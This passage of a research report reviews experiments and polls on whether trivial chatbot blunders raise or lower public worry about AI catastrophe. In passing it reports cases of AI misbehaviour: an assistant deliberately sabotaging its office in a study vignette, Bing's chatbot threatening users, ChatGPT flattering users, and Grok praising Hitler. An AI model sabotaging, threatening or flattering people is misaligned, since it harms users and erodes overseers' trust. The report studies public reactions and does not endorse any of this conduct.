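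Human oversight removed the effect. When participants learned that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, they rated the likelihood of a mistake at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone. This suggests that a reader who distrusts other chatbots after a blunder might still be calm about AI in a power station or an army, as long as she believes that people there check what it does.

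Longoni and colleagues also found that participants thought a second algorithm was more likely to repeat the first one's mistake (5.14) than a second brand was to repeat the first brand's mistake (4.21). If this applies to chatbots, an error by Google's AI would harm the reputation of AI more than the reputations of other technology companies. This matters for U, the second term in the model, because fear of losing control depends partly on what people think of the companies.

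Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for benefits from a state that used one than participants who read the same story about a person. In a study of software meant to prevent child abuse, participants rated their trust in a different police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and at 4.02 if it used a person.

The main studies compared an AI's failure with a person's failure and had no group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much the story itself raised people's expectations of error. Some participants may already have thought poorly of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues partly address this, because the gap between the AI and human conditions disappeared when they told participants that the algorithms differed from one another, and a general dislike of algorithms should have survived that. The failures were also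 much more serious than a consumer AI blunder, as people lost care, money and, in one case, a van.

Manoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral judgements. In their first experiment, with 720 people, participants held an assistant's sabotage against others of the same type to a similar extent whether the saboteur was a chatbot or a human. The double standard that the researchers describe appeared only in the second experiment, with 684 people. Participants there held the conduct against the whole group only when an AI was responsible, yet they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human who had done the same thing.

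Their questions also came closer to the idea of losing control than those in the trust studies. To measure how immoral an AI seemed, they asked about several kinds of bad behaviour, including how likely it was to do something illegal after an authority had told it not to. Someone who expects AIs in general to disobey has taken a step towards control inference. But the researchers averaged that item with five others, and the AI in the story had sabotaged its office on purpose.

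### Algorithm aversion

Much of this research builds on a finding that predates chatbots. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, describe five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people forecast outcomes such as business students' later success or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Some participants first watched an algorithm or a human make forecasts. Those who saw the algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and often chose the human instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. This tendency to judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same mistakes became known as algorithm aversion.

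Researchers have offered many explanations, including that people may expect machines to be nearly perfect or think machines can't learn from their mistakes. Tariq and colleagues propose that part of the effect may arise because people are harder on whichever option is unusual, rather than on machines in particular. In most earlier experiments, the unusual option was the algorithm.

Two studies with 1,199 participants tested this. In one, 594 people read about a college trying to identify applicants who were unlikely to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 such students. The researchers also varied which of the two was the normal option, meaning that it had been in place for ten years, 85% of similar institutions relied on it, and the admissions system depended on it. Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it concerned them on a scale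 from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Who made the mistake | When humans were the norm | When algorithms were the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Difference | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Making algorithms normal more than halved the bias against them. The table shows that participants became only slightly more lenient towards the algorithm, and that most of the change came from judging the human more harshly. When participants recommended who should do the job in future, they could be harder on a human who had erred than on an algorithm that had.

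Telling participants that an algorithm had been in use for a decade barely changed how serious they thought its mistake was. This counts somewhat against the idea that people will dismiss AI blunders once they are used to AI, because familiarity should weaken an event's signal value. People may still keep using a chatbot that everyone else uses. Real familiarity might also have a larger effect, since a description in an experiment is a weak substitute for ten years of experience.

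Algorithm aversion is also narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only whom people would rather rely on. Someone can prefer a human forecaster without thinking the algorithm is dangerous, and this preference would make her less exposed to the algorithm's mistakes.

### Fewer errors, but worse ones

Experiments in *To Err is (Not) Human* (Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak, 2022) found that people expect AI to make fewer errors than humans but to be more likely to make a severe one. Participants saw two lines on a graph. The steeper line represented a surgeon who made more errors, most of them minor. The flatter line represented one who made fewer errors but was about as likely to make a major error as a minor one. Most participants matched the flatter line to the robot surgeon. A version with a human driver and a driverless car gave the same result.

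Escoe and colleagues think people learn this from using computers. A person who gets a sum wrong is usually close to the right answer, but a computer that goes wrong may give an absurd one.

The belief affected what people were willing to let AI do. Participants imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain. They had no preference between a human and an AI if they needed an X-ray and only minor errors were possible, but they preferred the human if they needed their appendix removed and severe errors were possible. They were also warier of delivery by AI when the package was expensive.

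A comic blunder fits this picture of AI very well because it is a wildly wrong answer from a system that is usually right. Someone who holds the belief may laugh at the glue recommendation and still take it as a sample of what AI will do when it fails somewhere important. She need not think AI is weak, since in the C × U model C could stay the same while U rises. Microsoft and Google both defended their systems by saying that failures were rare, but this would give her little comfort, because she already expects failures to be rare and worries about how bad the next one will be.

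The experiments do not show that anyone reasons this far. The worst failures participants considered were a botched operation and a car or tram accident. These are local accidents, whereas many accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve criminals using AI to do harm or a system pursuing its own goals. The belief could make an AI-run weapon or power grid seem more frightening, but it has no obvious bearing on whether terrorists could use a chatbot to design a pathogen.

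### Risk stories and disappointed users

Most of these experiments showed people an error and little else, but people who encounter a real blunder have already read a good deal about what AI can do and what might go wrong. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, tried to separate these influences. They draw on SARF and expectancy violations theory, the idea that people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got. Under that theory, a mediocre answer should disappoint people more after a boastful product launch.

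The 491 participants considered asking an AI for health information, but none of them used it or saw any of its answers. Some first read material that stressed its convenience and practical value, while others read about inaccurate answers, missed warning signs and the harm of relying on it too much. The researchers described the AI as either a general-purpose or a professional model. Participants then read either that earlier users had found it better than they expected or that they had found it worse.

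The material about risk made the AI seem riskier than the material about benefits did, but on average it did not change people's attitudes towards using the AI or their intention to use it. People who read users' reports of being disappointed by the AI saw more risk, had a worse opinion of it and were less inclined to use it. Presenting the AI as a professional model had the opposite effects. The three influences interacted only weakly, and each interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

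Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing SARF on chatbots, although it covers only one part of the framework. Participants read a single message chosen by the researchers, with no friends or reporters to pass it on and alter it. The experiment also had no neutral message, so we can't tell whether the warnings raised perceived risk or the praise lowered it.

The split between perceived risk and intended use still suggests that a journalist who describes what could go wrong with AI may make readers more worried without changing what they do. A story about disappointed users, as most blunder stories are, may both worry readers and change what they do. Participants rated how risky it would be to consult one AI about their health, but they were not asked whether the same report made AI seem more dangerous to society.

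### From distrust to concern about catastrophe

The table sorts the main experiments by the mechanism that each comes closest to testing.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Expected accuracy, trust and use | Capability inference |
| Anthis and colleagues | Bids to use a tool, expected usefulness of AI | Capability inference |
| Longoni and colleagues | Expected errors by other algorithms, trust, willingness to use public services | Distrust spillover |
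| Manoli and colleagues | Moral judgements of one AI and of AIs as a group | Distrust spillover, with a hint of control inference |
| Tariq and colleagues | Seriousness of a mistake, choice of decision-maker | First step of distrust spillover |
| Escoe and colleagues | Expected severity of errors, willingness to use AI | Control inference, loosely |
| Liu and Zhang | Perceived risk, attitude and intention to use | First step of distrust spillover |

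Dreyfuss and Raux, Anthis and colleagues, and Longoni and colleagues measured only expected performance, trust and use. Tariq and colleagues also measured how serious a past mistake seemed. Manoli and colleagues, Escoe and colleagues, and Liu and Zhang went further and asked about immoral behaviour, severe errors and perceived risk, but their questions still concerned assistants, surgeons and health advice. None of the experiments tested displacement, because none measured whether an AI error made people think or worry less about another danger.

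Expected accuracy describes only how well a system does a familiar task now, so it differs from both terms in the C × U model. Someone can lower her opinion of Dewey without changing her forecast for the next decade, especially if she has noticed how quickly chatbots improve. She can also believe that an AI often makes mistakes without believing that its makers could not stop it.

Use is an even less direct measure. Usage data would not distinguish a person who feels safe because she has stopped using AI from one who has become frightened of it.

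Trust scores have the same ambiguity. Two parents might ask a chatbot about car seats, get advice about baby food, rate their trust in it at 2 out of 7, and choose the link to the articles. One might decide that a machine this incompetent will never be dangerous, while the other decides that people who can't build a chatbot that handles a question about car seats shouldn't build anything more powerful. Both parents would count as the same result in every experiment on trust and use, although one has become less worried about catastrophe and the other more.

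## Experiments on whether one AI risk displaces another

In a smaller group of experiments, researchers asked people about catastrophe, but they used warnings about AI rather than mistakes by AI. The largest experiment tested whether talk of extinction displaces worry about present harms, but not the reverse.

*AI and the falling sky*, a paper on AI ethics, makes the accusation behind this research, that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from present problems, such as who gets the benefits of AI. If so, other AI stories that grab headlines, such as a chatbot recommending glue on pizza, should divert attention too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the accusation into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have attracted the investment first, and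 the investment may then have prompted the talk. The paper also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands, and viral blunders fit that description fairly well.

### Existential headlines and everyday worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, who were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. Each headline came with the opening lines of its article. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

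In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, 4,800 Americans answered all three kinds of question.

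The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
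| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
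| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The existential headlines did what one would expect to worries about existential risk, although the effect was modest. Nearly all the changes in views of immediate harm were also upwards, if often too small to distinguish from chance. The awkward result is the drop of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. After adjustment it narrowly missed the conventional threshold. It may have been a contrast effect, since almost anything looks minor next to the end of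 humanity. (A contrast effect from a silly blunder would, if anything, make catastrophe look bigger.)

The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. A rough margin of error, calculated from the June coefficients and p-values, suggests that the existential headlines lowered none of the ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Headlines like these are therefore unlikely to displace much of people's worry about everyday harms.

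Participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, Gilardi summarised this as people being "much more worried about present risks". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the paper, objects that the ratings show only that people think existential harm is less likely, which is reasonable when the other harms are already happening. The objection seems right, because a person can think a disaster improbable and still worry a lot about it. Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. Either a ten-point scale is too coarse to capture the difference between a biased hiring decision and the end of civilisation, or many people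 did not picture the latter in any detail.

When Hoes and Gilardi tested statistically which answers tended to go together, ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, which gives some support to the null hypothesis. But the February participants raised their ratings of both after reading only about extinction, so the two are not fully independent.

### What the headlines about immediate harms did

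The participants who read about immediate dangers most resemble people who have just read about an AI blunder. If everyday problems displace worry about catastrophe, these participants should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did. A chart shows every group's average ratings in June, but the article's text discusses only the effects of the existential headlines and gives no effect size for this comparison. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* noticed this omission and saw no strong reason to assume that the finding also holds in reverse. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone could calculate the effect size.

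Even that figure would be an imperfect guide to the effect of blunders. A story about AI taking jobs presents it as good enough to replace people, whereas advice to eat rocks makes it look useless. The immediate-harm headlines therefore could not have led readers to infer that AI is incapable, as many blunders can. The headlines also weren't funny and didn't make anyone look foolish.

The experiments also removed the competition for attention that displacement depends on. Participants read five headlines once and then answered questions that named each risk. Outside a survey, people may not think about extinction after a week of chatbot jokes, because nobody prompts them to. Questions that direct attention to each risk can detect a change in worry but are poorly suited to detecting a change in attention, which is where Sisco and colleagues found displacement. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some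 participants to rank the risks and to rate the importance of other social issues, which would come closer to measuring attention, but their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact.

In the press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

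*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes the bolder political claim that concern about AI ethics has been "poisoning the well" for concern about existential risk. According to the post, the word "safety" has become so unwelcome in the US administration and among many in Congress that it is hard to get a hearing on extinction, although the same people will engage with the subject once someone explains it. The mechanism is guilt by association, which could operate even if everyone had unlimited attention. Blunders such as Google's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour might contribute to it. However, the post offers no data for the claim, and Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, not legislators.

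### A full article about everyday risks

Researchers in the United States tested a stronger message about everyday AI risks in May 2024. They had 877 people read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education, including serious errors and more surveillance. Another 829 read a matching article about AI's benefits in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

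The article about risks had much larger effects than the one about benefits. On seven-point scales, it lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. It also lowered agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.67 points, while the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. (The researchers report the same two numbers for support for developing AI further, which may be a copying error.) Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the article about risks and did not fall after the one about benefits.

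Two of the questions went beyond AI's everyday effects. People who had read about the risks agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. They were also more inclined, by 0.22 points, to say that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. So a story about schools and hospitals made people somewhat more cautious about future AI and a little less trusting of science in general. This fits distrust spillover and is mild evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry that everyday concerns use up.

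The study still falls short of evidence about catastrophe, because the researchers did not ask how likely a disaster was, and a person may want more testing because she expects more wrong diagnoses. The groups may also have differed in attentiveness, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not screen the control group this way, since it had no article to read. A page of argument about several dangers is also much more persuasive than a screenshot. When Bingaman and colleagues instead used a single sentence warning, among other things, that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% of those who read it supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message.

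### An hour of argument at Harvard

A survey at a public event gives some idea of how far people's estimates of extinction risk move when someone tries to change them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and the book's coauthor with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

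Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

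The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
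| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of wanting to be agreeable just after the speaker had made his case. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who filled in both. The fall among "experts" is based on two people, and the survey measured familiarity only at the end, when an hour of discussion could have changed people's sense of how much they had known beforehand.

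The audience was also very different from typical newspaper readers, because these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of humanity. Their median estimate before anyone spoke was 50%. AI researchers gave 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development.

The event is still useful for comparison. After an hour of direct argument, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before, though the ranges were up to 20 points wide and would have hidden small changes. A joke about a car wash takes ten seconds to read and contains no argument about extinction, so one such joke would probably move the average person less than the lecture moved this audience. The larger shift among newcomers fits the unplanned finding by Anthis and colleagues that easy errors most affect people who seldom follow AI news, but 15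 lecture-goers add little evidence for it.

### Do concrete harms lead people on to catastrophe?

Some campaigners want to use everyday harms from AI to build concern about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. Stories about jobs and children do not face these obstacles. If that is right, public attention to everyday AI problems could lead to concern about catastrophe, and campaigners should welcome it.

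Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so a typical participant saw each message about three times. Overall, messages about jobs were the most compelling, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

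This method makes people choose between messages, which avoids the common problem of participants rating everything highly. But one theme has to finish last even if all of them are persuasive, so the result does not show that extinction warnings have no effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that they do have one. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not ask participants afterwards how worried they were.

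In their ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of messages about inequality and mental health. People may therefore be less resistant to warnings of catastrophe in general than to the more abstract idea that AI itself ends humanity. However, the researchers suspected that world events had inflated the score for weapons.

The most important claim here is that mobilisation over everyday harms will spill over to catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single political cause. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help protect against catastrophe. In this account, the spillover happens through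 legislation, so voters could demand safer chatbots for teenagers and get a testing regime that also catches dangerous biology advice, even if they had never thought about pandemics.

So the argument does not depend on concern about everyday harms turning into concern about catastrophe, and the evidence does not show that this happens. According to the paper, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout. The researchers acknowledge that search data are a crude measure, but the data give no sign that the new interest had spread to extinction risk. A five-country survey in the same paper does identify a group, labelled "World Guardians", who worry about AI in warfare and politics as well as about deepfakes and jobs. But the researchers singled out this group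 partly because it was unusually concerned about AI, so its members would be expected to have several worries.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the spillover is "contingent" and that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans unless campaigners deliberately link each harm to broader rules. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which carried out the five-country survey, and the paper is advice on how to campaign. The paper also reports no tests of messages about AI blunders. Losing a job or a child is a concrete harm, but it doesn't embarrass a chatbot's maker the way a miscounted letter does, and a message about glue on pizza might well have ranked below one about extinction.

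### Attention and money outside the survey

Experiments don't capture the competition for attention and money. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk), Grunewald (2023) looked at where both went when talk of extinction surged in the spring of 2023, examining policy, web searches, social media followings and grants. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

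Funding is the most concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the surge, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for another critic of the industry, the Distributed AI Research Institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so the increases may reflect priorities from before the surge.

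Several prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge than before it. Grunewald used a simple statistical model to analyze web searches, controlling for general interest in AI. More interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, a subject much broader than AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The clearest sign of crowding out was the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald considered this weak evidence because an international summit has good reason to focus on global dangers.

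All of these comparisons are flawed because general interest in AI was growing fast, so critics might have gained even more money and followers if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald called each piece of evidence inconclusive on its own but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts from other AI risks.

Grunewald noticed that searches for existential risk fell back after the spring. This decline complicates any test for displacement in the opposite direction, because a researcher who found less interest in extinction in the weeks after a blunder would need to show that interest had not already been fading.

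*From Paperclips to Bombs* comes closer to showing that a consumer product can draw attention from distant AI risks to nearer ones. The study followed discussion of AI risk on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debating existential risk. Discussion shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and slightly further after GPT-4's. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks, so the forum had not split into rival camps. ChatGPT seems to have caused the shift by working impressively rather than by making mistakes, and it did so in a community that remained concerned about extinction.

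### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested this question directly by showing people a trivial AI blunder and then measuring their concern about catastrophe.

Some recent experiments come close to testing whether one AI risk displaces another. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo about either a visible or an invisible AI risk. The post came from one of six kinds of source, including scientists, governments and AI itself. Participants then reported their trust in AI and their fear of it, but these answers don't show which risk they feared, since a person can fear AI because of scams, surveillance or unemployment. In Germany, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* compared messages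 that stressed AI's risks with messages that stressed progress, both in an article and in a conversation with a chatbot, but it studied how people judge AI as a source of scientific information.

A proper test would randomly assign people to read about a silly blunder, such as the advice to put glue on pizza, or a menacing one, such as Bing's threats. Two other groups would read ordinary AI news or an equally funny story unrelated to AI, the latter to check that amusement alone could not explain the result. Before mentioning any risk, the researchers should ask which dangers come to mind, because displacement would show up in those answers. They could then ask how capable people expect AI to become, whether developers could control it, and how likely a catastrophe is. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

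Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Suppose the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, is 1.1 on a five-point scale. Researchers would need about 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.25 points, roughly what Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines explicitly about existential risk. If a blunder had a fifth of that effect, they would need about 7,600 per group, or more than 30,000 people for four groups. A null result from a small experiment would therefore be weak evidence that blunders have no effect.

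Hoes and Gilardi's public data may already allow an easier check. They launched their May study on 21 May 2024, the day before the first screenshot of Google's glue advice appeared, and their June study about three weeks later. The control groups in both studies rated the likelihood and impact of existential risks on the same ten-point scales without reading any headlines. Comparing the Americans in the two groups would show roughly how these ratings differed before and after one of the best-known AI blunders. The test would be weak because other AI news came out in those weeks, some May participants may have answered after the screenshots spread, and the May control group probably included only about 375 Americans.

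## Surveys and polls from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about human extinction, which researchers who study reactions to AI errors have not done. But pollsters do not control which AI news respondents have seen, so a poll can show how many people are worried and whether that number changed around the time of a blunder, but is much weaker evidence about why.

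### Which failures people recognise

A blunder can change people's views of AI only if they recognise it as a failure. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied which failures Americans recognise. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, drawing on publicly reported incidents, and assigned them at random to 960 people. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks for the African countries that start with K, and Waso says there are none, omitting Kenya. In another, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy gets a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts. The trivia error resembles a consumer AI blunder, while the recipe could cause a serious incident.

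Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures in how developers design and release their systems, such as collecting data they should not have used. This may limit control inference, because a reader who sees only the wrong answer has no particular reason to think about the people who built the system. But someone who knows little about data collection can still conclude, after reading Bing's threats, that Microsoft had lost control of its chatbot.

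An earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found that people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation. These are also the failures people see most often, so the result fits the availability heuristic.

Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, applied SARF to hallucination in a survey of 811 generative AI users in mainland China. Users who perceived more hallucination also tended to perceive more media hype about it. Those who perceived more hype saw greater risk and were more inclined to share information. Perceiving the government as ineffective was not directly linked to perceived risk. Users who saw more risk by either route were no more likely to check AI's answers.

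These are associations, so causation could run the other way. Someone who already considers AI risky may notice more errors and pay more attention to alarming headlines. The study was also about the risk from hallucination, not catastrophe. Still, it suggests that how people interpret the coverage matters as well as how they interpret the error, which is SARF's central claim.

### Whether the same people worry about errors and extinction

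If distrust spillover is common, people who distrust AI's answers should worry more about extinction than others do, and if capability inference is common, they should worry less. Testing this requires asking the same people about both their trust in AI's answers and their worry about extinction.

YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April and found that 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, and 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. These could be the same people or entirely different ones. If the two views were unrelated, about 20% of respondents would hold both (0.45 × 0.45). An overlap well above 20% would favour spillover, and one well below it would favour capability inference. YouGov's tables don show the overlap, because they break answers down by traits such as age, party and income, but not by answers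 to other questions. Even a large overlap might mean only that some people dislike AI in general.

In Hoes and Gilardi's data, ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, but a rougher comparison, between political groups, suggests that general worry about AI and worry about extinction go together. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Worry about extinction was also higher on the left, at 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in another poll that month, according to YouGov's *Liberals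 are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026). These group differences don't prove that the two worries go together in individuals.

Knowing more about AI does not seem to reduce fears of extinction. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about it, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

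People who use AI often are more positive about it. YouGov (2025) reported that in June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to benefit society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Frequent users presumably see the most wrong answers, so errors alone can't be enough to turn people against AI. But the comparison is biased, because people who did turn against AI over its errors have probably stopped using it. Confidence may also come from habit rather than understanding. Ognyanova, who worked on Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), said use seemed to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

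### One question over three years

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable data on attitudes to AI over several years are rare because most surveys are snapshots. YouGov, however, has asked people several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race". It put the question to a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to a much smaller one that November (YouGov, 2023).

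The table adds up the people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. The last column lists prominent blunders since the previous survey.

| Survey | Sample | Concerned | Very concerned | Blunders since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | 19% | Bing's chatbot (February 2023) |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | 18% | – |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | – | Gemini's founding fathers, AI Overviews, "strawberry" |
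| March 2025 | – | 37% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | 16% | ChatGPT's flattery, Grok on South Africa |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | 18% | Grok on Hitler, the car wash |
| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | – | – |

Three of these blunders have not come up earlier in this report. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. In May, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In July, days after YouGov's survey, Grok praised Hitler. The list of blunders is selective, and a different selection could make the series look different.

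The two September 2026 figures cannot be averaged to get a national figure because they leave out moderates, but they show that a national average would hide a large gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, so nearly all the change over the next three years was among liberals.

YouGov's sample also changed, from adults in 2023 to adult citizens in June 2025 and spring 2026. The change probably matters little, because non-citizens are fewer than a tenth of American adults. Even if their views differed from citizens' by 20 points, leaving them out would move the total by less than two points.

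YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser excludes such polls from his comparison because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% using a randomly recruited panel. The risk of bias is a good reason to distrust the exact level of concern in YouGov's series, but a weaker reason to distrust changes in that level, since a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out.

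Chance can also produce changes. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 survey. For the difference between two surveys of that size, the margin is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

The 7-point fall between November 2023 and late 2024 exceeds this. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds it, assuming the March sample was about as large. The 2-point rise after that could easily be chance.

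The share of people who were very concerned stayed between 16% and 19% in the four surveys with a published figure. The share who were unsure rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, concern was about 53% in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in 2026, so it was almost unchanged after three years of blunders.

### The fall to late 2024

Concern dropped by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024. In 2024, Google's AI recommended glue and ChatGPT miscounted letters, so we would expect this drop if the blunders reduced concern through displacement or capability inference.

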